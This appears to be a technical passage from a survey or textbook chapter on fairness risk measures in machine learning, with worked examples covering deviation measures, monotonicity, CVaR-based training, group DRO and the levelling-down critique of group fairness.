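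**Translation invariance** is the axiom behind Williamson and Menon's preference for differences over ratios. It is convincing when the zero point of the loss is arbitrary, but less obvious for error rates, where zero means no errors. Someone who thinks error rates of 1 and 3 percent are more unfair than rates of 21 and 23 percent will reject the axiom.

**Aversity** requires a penalty for any departure from equal risks. It rules out the mean, which is a coherent measure of risk but doesn't distinguish equal risks from unequal ones with the same average.

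**Law invariance** means that only the distribution of risks matters, not which subgroup has which risk. Williamson and Menon call this clearly desirable, but some sensible-looking rules fail it. One of Rockafellar and Uryasev's examples takes the worst outcome in each of several sets of circumstances and averages them. For classifier B, this rule could average the rates of the worse age band within each sex. If men have rates of 12 and 12 percent and women 28 and 28, the score is (12 + 28)/2 = 20. If each sex has one band at 12 and one at 28, the score is 28. The score changes even though the four rates are the same, because the rule also depends on how the rates are divided between the sexes.

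### Pairing deviations with risk measures

The penalised objective turns a deviation measure into an aggregator. A theorem of Rockafellar and Uryasev shows that we can also go the other way, and says when the resulting aggregator is monotonic. It concerns two classes of function:

- A regular measure of risk is convex, lower semicontinuous and averse, and gives a constant list its own value: R(c) = c.
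- A regular measure of deviation is a deviation measure that is convex and lower semicontinuous.

According to the theorem, the equations

R(Z) = E(Z) + D(Z) and D(Z) = R(Z) − E(Z)

pair each regular measure of risk with exactly one regular measure of deviation. R is positively homogeneous exactly when D is. The factor λ has disappeared because λD is itself a deviation measure, so D can absorb it.

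The mean is linear, so adding or subtracting it preserves convexity. R is averse exactly when D is positive. For example, the maximum corresponds to the largest distance above the mean m, because max L_s = m + (max L_s − m).

The condition for monotonicity is less obvious. R is monotonic exactly when

D(Z) ≤ sup Z − E(Z) for every Z

Here sup Z is the highest subgroup risk. Adding E(Z) to both sides turns the condition into R(Z) ≤ sup Z, so the aggregate score must never exceed the risk of the worst-off subgroup.

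A monotonic R meets this condition because raising every subgroup to the level of the worst-off one can't lower the score, and the resulting constant list scores exactly sup Z. The converse holds if R is also positively homogeneous, and therefore subadditive. If Z ≤ Z′, then since Z = Z′ + (Z − Z′), subadditivity gives R(Z) ≤ R(Z′) + R(Z − Z′). No entry of Z − Z′ is above zero, so the condition gives R(Z − Z′) ≤ 0, and therefore R(Z) ≤ R(Z′).

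Adding the mean to a regular measure of deviation does not always give a fairness risk measure, although Williamson and Menon say that the theorem lets us build one this way from any such measure. A regular deviation measure need not meet the condition for monotonicity, be positively homogeneous, or be law-invariant. The standard deviation, for example, is positively homogeneous and law-invariant but can fail the condition for monotonicity.

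### The standard deviation as a test case

In Remark 9 of their paper, Williamson and Menon say that the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation fails convexity, and so is not a fairness risk measure. This is a mistake. The standard deviation is the root-mean-square length of the list Z − E(Z), and lengths obey the triangle inequality:

σ(Z + Z′) ≤ σ(Z) + σ(Z′)

Multiplying a list by a positive number multiplies its standard deviation by the same number, so the inequality also holds for blends. This property is called convexity. For example, the error rates halfway between A and B are 11, 11, 19 and 29 percent. Their standard deviation is 7.4 points, which is lower than the average of A's and B's own standard deviations, 8.3 points. Convexity still holds when the mean is added to σ.

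The measure can fail to be monotonic. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2013), Williamson and Menon's main mathematical source, count the mean plus λσ among their regular measures of risk, which are all convex, but note that it is not monotonic in general. Grechuk, Malandii and colleagues, including Rockafellar and Uryasev, say the same in their 2025 update of that work, *The Risk Quadrangle in Risk Management, Optimization, Statistical Estimation, and Machine Learning*. They explain that the original definition of a regular measure left out monotonicity so that it could include this classical example. *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (2023) also classes the mean plus standard deviation as not monotonic, though this measure satisfies a weaker version of the property.

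Two subgroups are enough to find the point of failure. Let the worse-off subgroup have risk L_1 and population share p, and let the better-off one have risk L_0. The standard deviation is √(p(1−p)) · (L_1 − L_0), so

R(L) = (1−p)·L_0 + p·L_1 + λ√(p(1−p)) · (L_1 − L_0)

The terms in L_0 add up to

[(1−p) − λ√(p(1−p))] · L_0

When the bracket is negative, raising the better-off subgroup's risk lowers the score. This happens when

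λ > √((1−p)/p)

The limit is 3 if the worse-off subgroup makes up 10 percent of the population, 1 if it makes up half, and 1/3 if it makes up 90 percent. The penalty is therefore most likely to backfire when a small subgroup does better than everyone else.

The calculation explains the ranking at λ = 2. Classifier D's first three subgroups all have a rate of 10 percent, so we can treat them as one better-off subgroup with three quarters of the population. With p = 1/4, the limit is √3, or about 1.73. At λ = 2, the bracket is about −0.116. Raising the rate in those three subgroups from 10 to 25 percent turns classifier D into C and therefore changes the score by 15 × (−0.116), or about −1.7 points, from 26.7 to 25. A later section discusses the ethics of harming the better-off.

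Remark 9 also excludes a measure that can satisfy all seven axioms. For two equally large subgroups, the objective E(L) + (λ/2)·|L_1 − L_2| satisfies them whenever 0 < λ ≤ 1. At λ = 1, it equals the larger of the two risks.

Above the limit, training can become harder too. Take two equal subgroups, λ = 2, and a model with a single parameter θ. Suppose that one subgroup's risk is 1 whatever θ is, and the other's is θ². Both risks are convex in θ. Between θ = −1 and θ = 1, however, the objective is

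1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × θ² = 1.5 − 0.5θ²

which is highest at θ = 0, where the second subgroup has no loss at all. It has two separate minima, at −1 and 1, where that subgroup's risk has risen to 1 and the first subgroup has gained nothing. Rockafellar and Uryasev note that this problem doesn't arise when losses are linear in the quantities being chosen, as they often are for an investor choosing portfolio weights. In machine learning, subgroup risks are rarely linear in the model's parameters.

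Other deviation measures have limits on λ as well. For four equal subgroups, the largest values that keep the mean plus λD monotonic are:

| Deviation measure | Largest λ |
|---|---|
| Range | 0.25 |
| Largest distance from the mean | 0.33 |
| Standard deviation | 0.58 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 0.67 |
| Largest distance above the mean | 1 |
| Upper semideviation | 1.15 |

All six limits on λ come from the list 20, 20, 20, 0, the mirror image of classifier A. Its mean is 15 and its highest risk is 20, so λD can add at most 5 points to the mean. When D is the range, for example, it equals 20, so λ can't exceed 5/20.

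With n equal subgroups, the limit is 1/√(n−1) for the standard deviation and 1/n for the range, so both shrink as n grows. With 60 subgroups they are about 0.13 and 0.017, too small for either penalty to have much effect. The limit for the mean absolute deviation never drops below 0.5, and the limits for the two one-sided measures never drop below 1. This seems a good reason to prefer a one-sided measure when there are many subgroups. The one-sided measure based on conditional value at risk, which the next section explains, is monotonic when added to the mean.

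### Convex fairness measures without monotonicity

Tsang and Shehadeh work in operations research, where the outcomes to equalise might be people's travel times to the nearest clinic. Their convex fairness measures are deviation measures that satisfy six axioms: continuity, normalisation (zero exactly when all outcomes are equal), symmetry, translation invariance, positive homogeneity and convexity. For a deviation measure, translation invariance means that adding a constant to every outcome leaves the score unchanged.

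They prove that every such measure has a description in terms of weights. Sort the n outcomes from lowest to highest, and multiply them by weights that increase in the same order and sum to zero:

w_1·u_(1) + w_2·u_(2) + … + w_n·u_(n)

Here u_(1) is the lowest outcome and u_(n) the highest. A convex fairness measure is the largest value this sum takes over a fixed set of weight lists, which Tsang and Shehadeh call the dual set. For the range with four subgroups, the set contains only (−1, 0, 0, 1). The standard deviation needs infinitely many lists, and the one that gives the largest value depends on the data. For classifier A, that list is about (−0.14, −0.14, −0.14, 0.43), and for B it is (−0.25, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

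These weights show when monotonicity fails. With four equal subgroups, the mean gives each a weight of 0.25, so the penalised objective gives the subgroup at rank i a weight of 0.25 + λw_i. For classifier A at λ = 2, the three better-off subgroups have weights of about −0.04, so more errors in them would lower the score. In a monotonic aggregator, none of these weights is negative and they sum to 1, so they can serve as the population shares of an imaginary population. For positively homogeneous measures, R is the highest mean risk over a set of such reweighted populations. Grechuk and colleagues call monotonicity a "watershed requirement" for this interpretation.

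The monotonicity axiom separates this system from Williamson and Menon's. Adding the mean to any convex fairness measure of equally sized subgroups gives a result that satisfies the other six axioms. Tsang and Shehadeh let the user multiply the fairness measure by any positive number λ before adding it to a measure of inefficiency, such as total travel time. With a finite number of equally sized subgroups, a small enough λ always restores monotonicity, because the weights in the dual set can't be arbitrarily negative. So in practice, the two systems differ in whether they cap λ.

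Tsang and Shehadeh show that with only two subgroups, every convex fairness measure is a constant times |u_1 − u_2|. The choice of deviation measure then affects only the size of λ. With three or more subgroups, different measures can lead to different decisions.

### Malfare and independence

Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, starts from welfare economics instead of finance. Economists use welfare functions to combine many people's wellbeing into one number. Cousins defines "malfare" as the corresponding measure of overall harm, so that a learning algorithm can directly minimise the malfare of the subgroup risks.

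Several of Cousins's axioms resemble Williamson and Menon's, including symmetry, continuity and a rule that doubling every risk doubles the score. A transfer principle requires that moving risks closer to the mean, without changing the mean, never raises malfare. Strict monotonicity requires malfare to rise if some subgroup's risk rises and no other subgroup's falls, though Cousins relaxes this when some risks are zero. Only independence of unconcerned agents has no counterpart among the seven. It requires that if two predictors have the same risk in some subgroup, the size of that shared risk does not affect which predictor ranks higher.

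Together, these axioms leave only the power means. With r for the exponent and p_s for the population shares, malfare is

(p_1·L_1^r + p_2·L_2^r + … + p_n·L_n^r)^(1/r), with r ≥ 1

At r = 1 this is the mean, and as r grows without limit it approaches the maximum. At r = 2, classifier D scores 15.2, A 17.3, B 21.5 and C 25. C comes last here, whereas B came last under the mean plus one standard deviation. The maximum ranks C level with D, but no finite r can do so because of strict monotonicity.

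For r greater than 1, power means satisfy six of the seven axioms and fail translation invariance. With r = 2, A scores 17.3, slightly worse than the 17 scored by a predictor with a 17 percent error rate in every subgroup. If both predictors' error rates rise by 10 points in every subgroup, A scores 26.5 and the other scores 27, so the ranking reverses. The same gaps between subgroups raise the score by less when overall error is higher, which will appeal to people who prefer to compare rates by ratio.

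Translation-invariant measures can in turn fail independence. One example is the average risk of the worse-off half of four equal subgroups, which satisfies all seven axioms. Suppose one predictor has rates of 10, 10 and 30 percent in the first three subgroups, another has 22 percent in each, and both have the same rate in the fourth. If that shared rate is zero, the first predictor has the lower average, 20 percent against 22. If it is 40 percent, the second does, 31 percent against 35. The choice therefore depends on a subgroup that both predictors treat the same. This violates Cousins's axiom, but someone who cares most about the worst-off will think it reasonable, because a rate of 30 percent matters less when another subgroup has 40.

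Cousins's *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) compares power means with Gini malfare functions, which sort the subgroup risks and give the highest ones the most weight. Gini functions are translation-invariant, like Williamson and Menon's measures. Cousins finds that only the mean and the maximum satisfy the axioms of both families. The mean fails aversity, so only the maximum is also a fairness risk measure by Williamson and Menon's definition. Under the 2021 axioms, the maximum is only a limiting case, because it ignores improvements in every subgroup except the worst-off.

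## Conditional value at risk: between the average and the worst subgroup

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, lies between the mean and the maximum. Each person is assigned their subgroup's risk, and CVaR is the average risk over the worst-off fraction 1 − α of the population, where α is between 0 and 1. CVaR satisfies all seven axioms for every such α, and Williamson and Menon build their training method on it.

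### Averaging over the worst-off

With n equally large subgroups, CVaR is the mean of the n(1 − α) highest subgroup risks. With four subgroups and α = 0.5, the tail holds two subgroups, so classifier A scores (30 + 10)/2 = 20 percent and B scores 28 percent. If n(1 − α) isn't a whole number, the subgroup with the lowest risk in the tail gets a fractional weight. At α = 0.6, the tail holds 1.6 subgroups, so A scores (30 + 0.6 × 10)/1.6 = 22.5 percent.

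Williamson and Menon print this formula with nα in place of n(1 − α), which must be a slip. As α approaches 1, the printed version would average over all the subgroups, but they correctly say on the same page that CVaR then approaches the maximum. For classifier A at α = 0.25, the printed formula gives 30 percent, the risk of the worst subgroup alone, instead of 16.7 percent, the mean risk of the worst three.

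They define CVaR as the expected risk given that the risk exceeds its α-quantile, and in a footnote they set aside the complications that arise when single values have positive probability. Those complications always arise with finitely many subgroups. At α = 0.5, A's quantile is 10 percent and only the fourth subgroup's risk exceeds it, so the definition gives 30 percent instead of 20 percent. For C, no subgroup's risk exceeds the quantile, so CVaR is undefined.

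CVaR avoids the quantile's fault described in the previous section. When we split A's men and women by age, CVaR at α = 0.75 rises from 20 to 30, while the quantile falls.

### The threshold formula

Rockafellar and Uryasev found in 2000 that CVaR is the answer to a simple minimisation problem:

CVaR_α(L) = minimum over ρ of { ρ + (p_1·[L_1 − ρ]₊ + … + p_n·[L_n − ρ]₊) / (1 − α) }

Here [x]₊ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise. As *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) points out, the formula doesn't need a continuous distribution, so it gives the right answer for A and C.

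The bracket [L_s − ρ]₊ is the amount by which a subgroup's risk exceeds the threshold ρ (rho), and the sum is the average excess over the whole population. Dividing by 1 − α turns this into an average over the tail alone. The first term, ρ, adds back the part of the tail's risk below the threshold.

Raising ρ by one point adds a point to the first term and lowers the second by the share of people above ρ, divided by 1 − α. The change therefore lowers the total only while more than a fraction 1 − α of the population is above ρ, so the best threshold ρ is the α-quantile. For classifier A at α = 0.5, the expression equals 25 at ρ = 5 and 22.5 at ρ = 15. The minimum is at ρ = 10, where the average excess is 5 points and the total is 10 + 5/0.5 = 20.

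### The worst reweighting

CVaR is also the highest mean risk that we can produce by changing the subgroups' shares within limits:

CVaR_α(L) = maximum over q of q_1·L_1 + … + q_n·L_n

The new shares q_s must be non-negative, sum to 1 and satisfy q_s ≤ p_s/(1 − α). *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues, 2026) starts from this form but uses α for the size of the tail, which is 1 − α here. At α = 0.5, no subgroup's share may more than double. For A, the worst reweighting gives half the weight to the fourth subgroup and half to the others, so the weighted average is again 20.

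The two formulas give the same value. For any allowed q and any threshold ρ, the reweighted mean equals ρ plus the q-weighted sum of the differences L_s − ρ, because the shares sum to 1. Replacing the negative differences with zero cannot lower this value, and neither can then replacing each q_s with its limit p_s/(1 − α). The result is the expression inside the minimisation formula, so the reweighted mean never exceeds that expression. The two are equal when ρ is the quantile and q gives every subgroup above it the largest share allowed, with the leftover weight on subgroups exactly at the threshold.

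In this form, CVaR is an upper bound on the average risk of any collection of subgroups that makes up at least a fraction 1 − α of the population. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) states the general result and adds that the bound may not be attained. For classifier A at α = 0.6, CVaR is 22.5 percent, but the average risk of such a collection is at most 20 percent, because it takes at least two subgroups to make up 40 percent of the population.

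### From one limit to the other

As α goes to 0, the tail includes everyone and CVaR becomes the mean. As α goes to 1, CVaR becomes the maximum. With finitely many subgroups, it reaches the maximum before α reaches 1. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) notes that CVaR equals the maximum as soon as 1 − α is no larger than the probability of the worst outcome. For four equal subgroups, that happens at α = 0.75. For 60 equal subgroups, it happens at about 0.983, and at 0.75 CVaR is still an average over the worst 15. The same α can therefore give quite different measures when a population is divided differently.

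The four classifiers score as follows, in percent:

| α | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 13.8 |
| 0.25 | 16.7 | 22.7 | 25.0 | 15.0 |
| 0.5 | 20.0 | 28.0 | 25.0 | 17.5 |
| 0.7 | 26.7 | 28.0 | 25.0 | 22.5 |
| 0.75 | 30.0 | 28.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

The order of A, B and C reverses completely between the first row and the last. To find where it changes, write t for the tail share 1 − α. A's fourth subgroup is 20 points worse than its other three and holds a quarter of the population. While t is at least 0.25, A therefore scores 10 + (0.25 × 20)/t, or 10 + 5/t. B scores 12 + 8/t while t is at least 0.5, and 28 below that. C always scores 25. The crossings are:

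- B and C: 12 + 8/t = 25 gives t = 8/13, so α ≈ 0.385.
- A and C: 10 + 5/t = 25 gives t = 1/3, so α ≈ 0.667.
- A and B: 10 + 5/t = 28 gives t = 5/18, so α ≈ 0.722.

Two people who both want to give priority to worse-off subgroups could disagree about whether A or C is better if one chooses α = 0.6 and the other chooses α = 0.75. D avoids this problem because it has the lowest score for every α below 0.75 and ties with C for the lowest from 0.75 on.

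### CVaR as a deviation measure

Subtracting the mean gives the CVaR deviation, which measures how far the tail lies above the average:

D(L) = CVaR_α(L) − E(L)

At α = 0.5 the deviation is 5 points for A, 8 for B, 0 for C and 3.75 for D. At α = 0.75 the deviations are 15, 8, 0 and 11.25, each equal to the largest distance above the mean. B becomes more even than A by this measure when α passes about 0.615. A keeps the better aggregate score until α reaches 0.722, because its mean is lower.

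*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* derives the same quantity, the CVaR deviation, from the effect of a population change on the mean risk. If a small fraction ε of the weight moves from the actual shares to the worst reweighting, the mean risk rises by ε times the CVaR deviation. For classifier A at α = 0.75, moving a tenth of the weight in this way would raise the error rate by 1.5 percentage points, from 15 to 16.5 percent.

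Adding the deviation to the mean, as in the penalised objective with λ = 1, simply gives back CVaR. With other values of λ the objective is

E(L) + λ·D(L) = (1 − λ)·E(L) + λ·CVaR_α(L)

For λ between 0 and 1, this is a blend of two monotonic measures, so it is monotonic too. When λ is above 1, the mean has a negative coefficient. A subgroup wholly outside the tail then has a negative total weight of (1 − λ)·p_s, so extra errors in that subgroup improve the score.

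Classifiers C and D show the failure at α = 0.75. C scores 25 for every λ, while D scores 13.75 + 11.25λ. They tie at λ = 1, and any larger λ ranks C ahead of D, as λ = 2 did with the standard deviation.

λ can exceed 1 without breaking monotonicity only if α is smaller than the smallest subgroup's share, because only then is part of every subgroup always in the tail. With four equal subgroups and α = 0.1, for example, λ could go as high as 3. But the penalty is weak at such a low α, so raising α and leaving λ at 1 is a better way to put more weight on the worse-off subgroups.

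### Training with CVaR

For training, Williamson and Menon put the minimisation formula inside the search for a predictor. They look for the predictor f and the threshold ρ that together minimise

ρ + ([L_1(f) − ρ]₊ + … + [L_n(f) − ρ]₊) / (n(1 − α))

where each L_s(f) is the average loss on the training examples from subgroup s. This version gives every subgroup the weight 1/n. Their general definition uses population shares, and they don't comment on the change.

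One way to carry out the search goes as follows:

1. Compute the current model's average loss in each subgroup.
2. Set ρ to the α-quantile of these averages.
3. Drop the subgroups below ρ, and work out which small change to the model's parameters would most reduce the loss in the rest.
4. Make that change and return to step 1.

The set of hard subgroups changes during training. Once a subgroup's loss falls below the threshold, the subgroup stops influencing the next step, but it rejoins the set if its loss grows again. Subgroups exactly at the threshold must keep the leftover weight from the reweighting formula. For A at α = 0.5, this weight is half of the total.

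The threshold and the model also have to be optimised together. Suppose training at α = 0.5 has reached classifier C, with ρ = 25. No subgroup's risk exceeds 25 under either C or D, so with ρ fixed the two classifiers get the same score, even though D's CVaR is 17.5. With C fixed, recomputing ρ gives 25 again. An algorithm that finishes optimising one before turning to the other could therefore stop at C. Optimising both at once avoids this, and the joint problem is convex when every subgroup risk is convex in the model's parameters.

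The error rate isn't convex, so training uses a surrogate loss. Williamson and Menon choose the squared hinge loss, [1 − y·f(x)]₊², where the true label y is +1 or −1 and the sign of the score f(x) is the prediction. The loss is zero for a correct prediction with |f(x)| of at least 1, and for a wrong prediction it grows with the confidence |f(x)|.

### The 2019 experiments

Williamson and Menon tested the method on a synthetic two-dimensional dataset from Donini and colleagues and on the UCI Adult data, with gender as the sensitive feature. They trained linear classifiers at nine values of α, from 0.1 to 0.9, and repeated this on 100 random splits into 80 percent training and 20 percent test data. Their baselines were a support vector machine (SVM), which is a standard classifier with no fairness term, and Donini and colleagues' fair-ERM, which constrains the gap between subgroups on cases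 with a positive true label.

They measured accuracy by balanced error, which counts positive and negative cases equally, and fairness by the gap in true positive rates. Raising α made predictions less accurate and narrowed the gap. On a single split, they compared this trade-off with the baselines and found CVaR generally competitive with fair-ERM, even though fair-ERM targets the gap directly and CVaR doesn't.

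But two subgroups are a poor test of a method meant for many. With two equally weighted subgroups and α up to 0.5, CVaR works out as

E(L) + α/(2(1 − α)) · |L_1 − L_2|

This is the two-subgroup standard-deviation objective from the previous section, with λ = α/(1 − α). At α = 0.5 it reaches the larger of the two risks and stays there for every higher α. Five of the nine settings therefore have the same objective, so any difference between their results must come from something else, such as the solver or the tuning of regularisation (the penalty that keeps a model's parameters small).

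The surrogate loss is a further limit, because subgroups with equal surrogate risks can have different error rates. Suppose that in one subgroup 10 percent of people get a wrong prediction with a score of size 2, which gives a loss of 9 each. In another subgroup, 40 percent get a wrong prediction with a score of size 0.5, which gives a loss of 2.25 each. If the correct predictions have zero loss, both subgroups have a risk of 0.9, so the training objective doesn't distinguish between them, although the second has four times the error rate. Williamson and Menon acknowledge that their method explicitly evens out only the squared hinge loss.

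They also tried a numerical sensitive feature with so many values that nearly every person in the Adult data became a separate subgroup. The classifier's scores varied less across people at α = 0.9 than at α = 0.1. This shows that the method runs on such data, but it is little evidence of fairness with respect to the feature. When every value is distinct, each "subgroup risk" is one person's loss, and the formula no longer depends on the feature. It becomes the average of the largest individual losses, which Fan and colleagues had proposed in 2017 for robustness, with no fairness aim.

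### Training for the worst subgroup

At its upper limit, CVaR is the risk of the worst subgroup. The problem of finding the predictor that minimises this risk is called minimax fairness in research on algorithmic fairness, and group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) in research on robustness. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (November 2026) still states the problem in this form.

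Group DRO is commonly written, following Sagawa and colleagues (2020), as minimizing the predictor's mean risk under the worst weighting q of the groups. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) uses this form and lists applications in healthcare, recommendation and language processing. This form is the reweighting formula for CVaR without the limit on q_s. Because the mean risk is linear in the weights, the worst weighting always puts all the weight on a single group, as *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) explains. CVaR's limit on the weights prevents one small subgroup from determining the whole objective.

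Hashimoto and colleagues (2018) used a related method for cases where nobody knows which group a person belongs to, concentrating on the individual examples with the highest losses. *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues, 2024) connects this approach to CVaR over individuals. No group above a chosen size can have an average loss higher than this CVaR, even if the group is defined only after training.

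The guarantee is much weaker without group labels. Classifier A is wrong about 15 percent of people. Without labels, we must allow for any quarter of the population, including one that contains all of these people, so the best guarantee at α = 0.75 is an error rate of at most 60 percent. When the four subgroups are known, the bound is 30 percent.

Papadaki and colleagues also identify a weakness that CVaR shares with worst-group training. Cases below the threshold have no influence, so training may settle on a model that serves them worse than necessary. Their remedy is to minimise

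(1 − ε)·CVaR + ε·mean

for some ε between 0 and 1, which is the penalised objective with λ = 1 − ε. At α = 0.75, plain CVaR can't separate C from D. With ε = 0.1, D scores 23.9 and C still scores 25. Even a tiny ε settles such ties in favour of the classifier that helps some subgroups and harms none, so there is little reason to leave it out.

### Work since 2025

Dentcheva and Tian (2025), in *Robust and Fair Multi-Class Classification via Systemic Risk*, applied coherent risk measures to multi-class classification. They score the errors in each true class with one risk measure and combine the class scores with another. For the second measure, they consider two options. One is a blend of mean and CVaR, like the one above, and the other is the mean plus κ times the upper semideviation, with κ at most 1 to keep the measure monotonic. They prove that their training algorithm converges and that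 the computation it requires grows linearly with the number of data points.

A year later, *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures* (Dentcheva and Tian, 2026) added a middle level that combines the risks of the sensitive groups within each class. Its experiments use the semideviation, so they test coherent aggregation in general, not CVaR in particular. The main fairness score is the lowest group true positive rate divided by the highest, so 1 means equal rates. On the Adult data with three racial groups, the new classifier averaged 0.88 over 100 runs, against 0.74 for a plain SVM. Assigning the wrong race to a fifth of the training examples barely changed the new classifier's score.

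A second set of experiments predicted public health insurance coverage. Dentcheva and Tian trained on data from California and tested in eight states, including California. Averaged over the states, the ratios were:

| Subgroups | Plain SVM | Coherent-risk classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sex (2) | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Race (5) | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Sex and race (10) | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The gain grows with the number of subgroups. With ten subgroups, a rival method that imposes fairness constraints during training did worse than the plain SVM, at 0.53. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, hardly changed. But it fell in Florida, Georgia and Texas, where the new classifier scored lowest of all the methods. In Texas it dropped from 0.67 to 0.64.

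Dentcheva and Tian's follow-up test suggests that subgroup aggregation does not fully explain these gains. They varied the strength of the penalty at each level separately over 20 runs. On the Adult data, grouped by sex, raising the group-level penalty from 0 to 1 increased the ratio from 0.85 to 0.95. On the insurance data, the same change had almost no effect, and the improvement came from the penalty on differences between classes. They attribute the group-level penalty's small effect there to coverage rates that were already close across groups.

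CVaR has also been used in applied work. *Leakage-Controlled Multimodal Learning for Diagnosis and Progression Prediction in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (2026) adds two CVaR penalties to a model's training loss, each with α = 0.7 and a weight of 0.1. One is over three patient cohorts and the other is over groups of patients with different accompanying illnesses. With three equally weighted cohorts, CVaR at α = 0.7 equals the largest cohort loss. However, the paper sets ρ to an interpolated quantile instead of minimising over it, so the penalty is slightly above that loss. For cohort losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, it would be 0.62.

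Atbir and colleagues address how far a CVaR measured on training data can be trusted on new data. They derive PAC-Bayesian bounds, which are guarantees that hold with high probability over the choice of training sample. For losses between 0 and 1, one of their bounds says that the true CVaR exceeds the measured one by at most the square root of the average, over subgroups, of

(K + ln(2n√m_s / δ)) / (2(1 − α)·m_s)

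Here m_s is the number of examples from subgroup s, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. K is zero or more and reflects how far training has moved the model from its starting point.

Small subgroups and small tails both loosen the bound. With four equal subgroups of 1,000 examples each, δ = 0.05 and the most favourable case, K = 0, the margin is 6.5 percentage points for the mean and 13 points at α = 0.75. With only 100 examples per subgroup, the margin at α = 0.75 grows to 38 points, which is too wide to tell any of the four classifiers apart.

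Atbir and colleagues also trained models to minimise these bounds directly on four imbalanced datasets, treating each class as a subgroup. The bound was always tightest for values of α that put the measure near the plain mean, but models trained with those values of α did not have the best F-scores. The bound therefore can't be used to choose α, and Atbir and colleagues leave that choice to the user.

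## Levelling down: when a smaller gap helps nobody

Suppose a clinic replaces classifier D, whose error rates in four subgroups are 10, 10, 10 and 25 percent, with classifier C, whose error rate is 25 percent in every subgroup. If each subgroup has 1,000 patients, errors rise from 550 to 1,000. All 450 extra errors fall on the first three subgroups, and the fourth gains nothing. Yet every deviation measure drops to zero. Philosophers call such a change levelling down, because it shrinks a gap by making better-off people worse off without helping anyone.

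Aggregators give a different result because they also count the mean error rate, which rises by 11.25 percentage points from D to C. With CVaR at α = 0.5, the deviation falls by only 3.75 points, so the score rises by 7.5 points. With the maximum, the deviation falls by 11.25 points, which cancels the rise in the mean. Monotonicity is the axiom that a score can't fall unless some subgroup's risk falls. The fall in deviation therefore can't exceed the rise in the mean here, so no fairness risk measure ranks C above D. The axiom does allow ties, which is why the maximum can give C and D the same score.

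An engineer who minimises the overall error subject to a limit on the gap loses this protection. If the range may not exceed 5 points and C and D are the only candidates, the engineer has to choose C. A hard limit acts like a penalty whose λ can grow as large as necessary.

### The argument that methods level down by default

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is a common result of how researchers pursue group fairness. If fairness means only a small gap, then harming the better-off group counts as much as helping the worse-off one. They call this "strict egalitarianism by default" because few of these researchers have defended the view that equality is all that matters.

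Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that equality can hold at any level. A classifier satisfies demographic parity whether it accepts everyone, no one or 40 percent of each group. Developers usually pick the most accurate classifier that is equal enough. Changing a prediction reduces accuracy least when the model is unsure about it, and every group has some uncertain predictions. So closing a gap with the least loss of accuracy usually means changing uncertain predictions in both groups, turning rejections into acceptances in one and acceptances into rejections in the other. They cite a 2017 proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that this strategy is optimal when the model's confidence scores match the true probabilities.

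They illustrate levelling down with a system that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall (true positive rate) for Black patients than for white patients. Developers can first relabel some uncertain Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. At some point, further relabelling would reduce accuracy too much. Developers can then close the remaining gap only by relabelling some white patients as low risk, which misses more of their cancers without helping Black patients.

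In an invented example, recall is 60 percent for Black patients and 80 percent for white patients, and changing either group's recall by x points lowers accuracy by x² units, because the later changes involve cases the model classifies with more confidence. The way to equalise recall with the least loss of accuracy is to move both groups to 70 percent, which loses 10² + 10² = 200 units. Raising Black patients' recall to 80 percent would lose 400. But if developers accepted the same 200-unit loss to raise only Black patients' recall, it would reach about 74 percent and white patients' recall would stay at 80, so both groups would do better than at 70.

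Whether the move to 70 and 70 counts as levelling down therefore depends on what it is compared with. One group gains and the other loses relative to the original system, but both lose relative to 74 and 80. Mittelstadt and colleagues focus on the second comparison and reserve the term for losses that are not needed for someone else to gain.

Mittelstadt and colleagues' experiments don't show how often this happens. They ran standard examples from two fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. When they used Fairlearn on the Adult data to equalise selection rates, true positive rates and true negative rates in turn, the advantaged group's rate fell and the disadvantaged group's rose each time. An AI Fairness 360 method that reweights the training examples had the same effect. They concede that these may not be genuine cases of levelling down, because nobody had checked whether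 the advantaged group's loss was necessary.

A 2022 computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues, which Mittelstadt and colleagues also discuss, provides stricter evidence. Most of the fairness methods it tested narrowed the gap in true positive rates but lowered the average rate in every group. Mittelstadt and colleagues suspect that the models had deteriorated. Large vision models can fit their training images perfectly, so only held-out images reveal which groups they serve badly. None of the methods had used held-out images to measure error rates.

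As a remedy, they propose replacing the limit on the gap with a minimum acceptable rate for every group. For the four classifiers, the equivalent is a ceiling on every subgroup's error rate. With a ceiling of 25 percent, both C and D qualify, and the engineer can choose D for its lower overall error.

### A fairness measure meant to detect levelling down

Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Without Leveling Down*, make the same complaint about differential fairness, the log-ratio measure from Foulds and colleagues, which they apply to any performance rate. In their example, one model has true positive rates of 0.50 in its worst-off subgroup and 0.60 in its best-off, while another has 0.65 and 0.95. The first model counts as fairer because its differential fairness is 0.18, compared with 0.38 for the second, although the second has higher rates in both its worst-off and best-off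 subgroups. The first would also count as fairer by the range, with a gap of 10 points compared with 30.

They add that overall accuracy may not show the harm. When there are many intersectional subgroups, most people are in neither the best-off nor the worst-off subgroup, so a model can get much worse for either one while its overall accuracy hardly changes.

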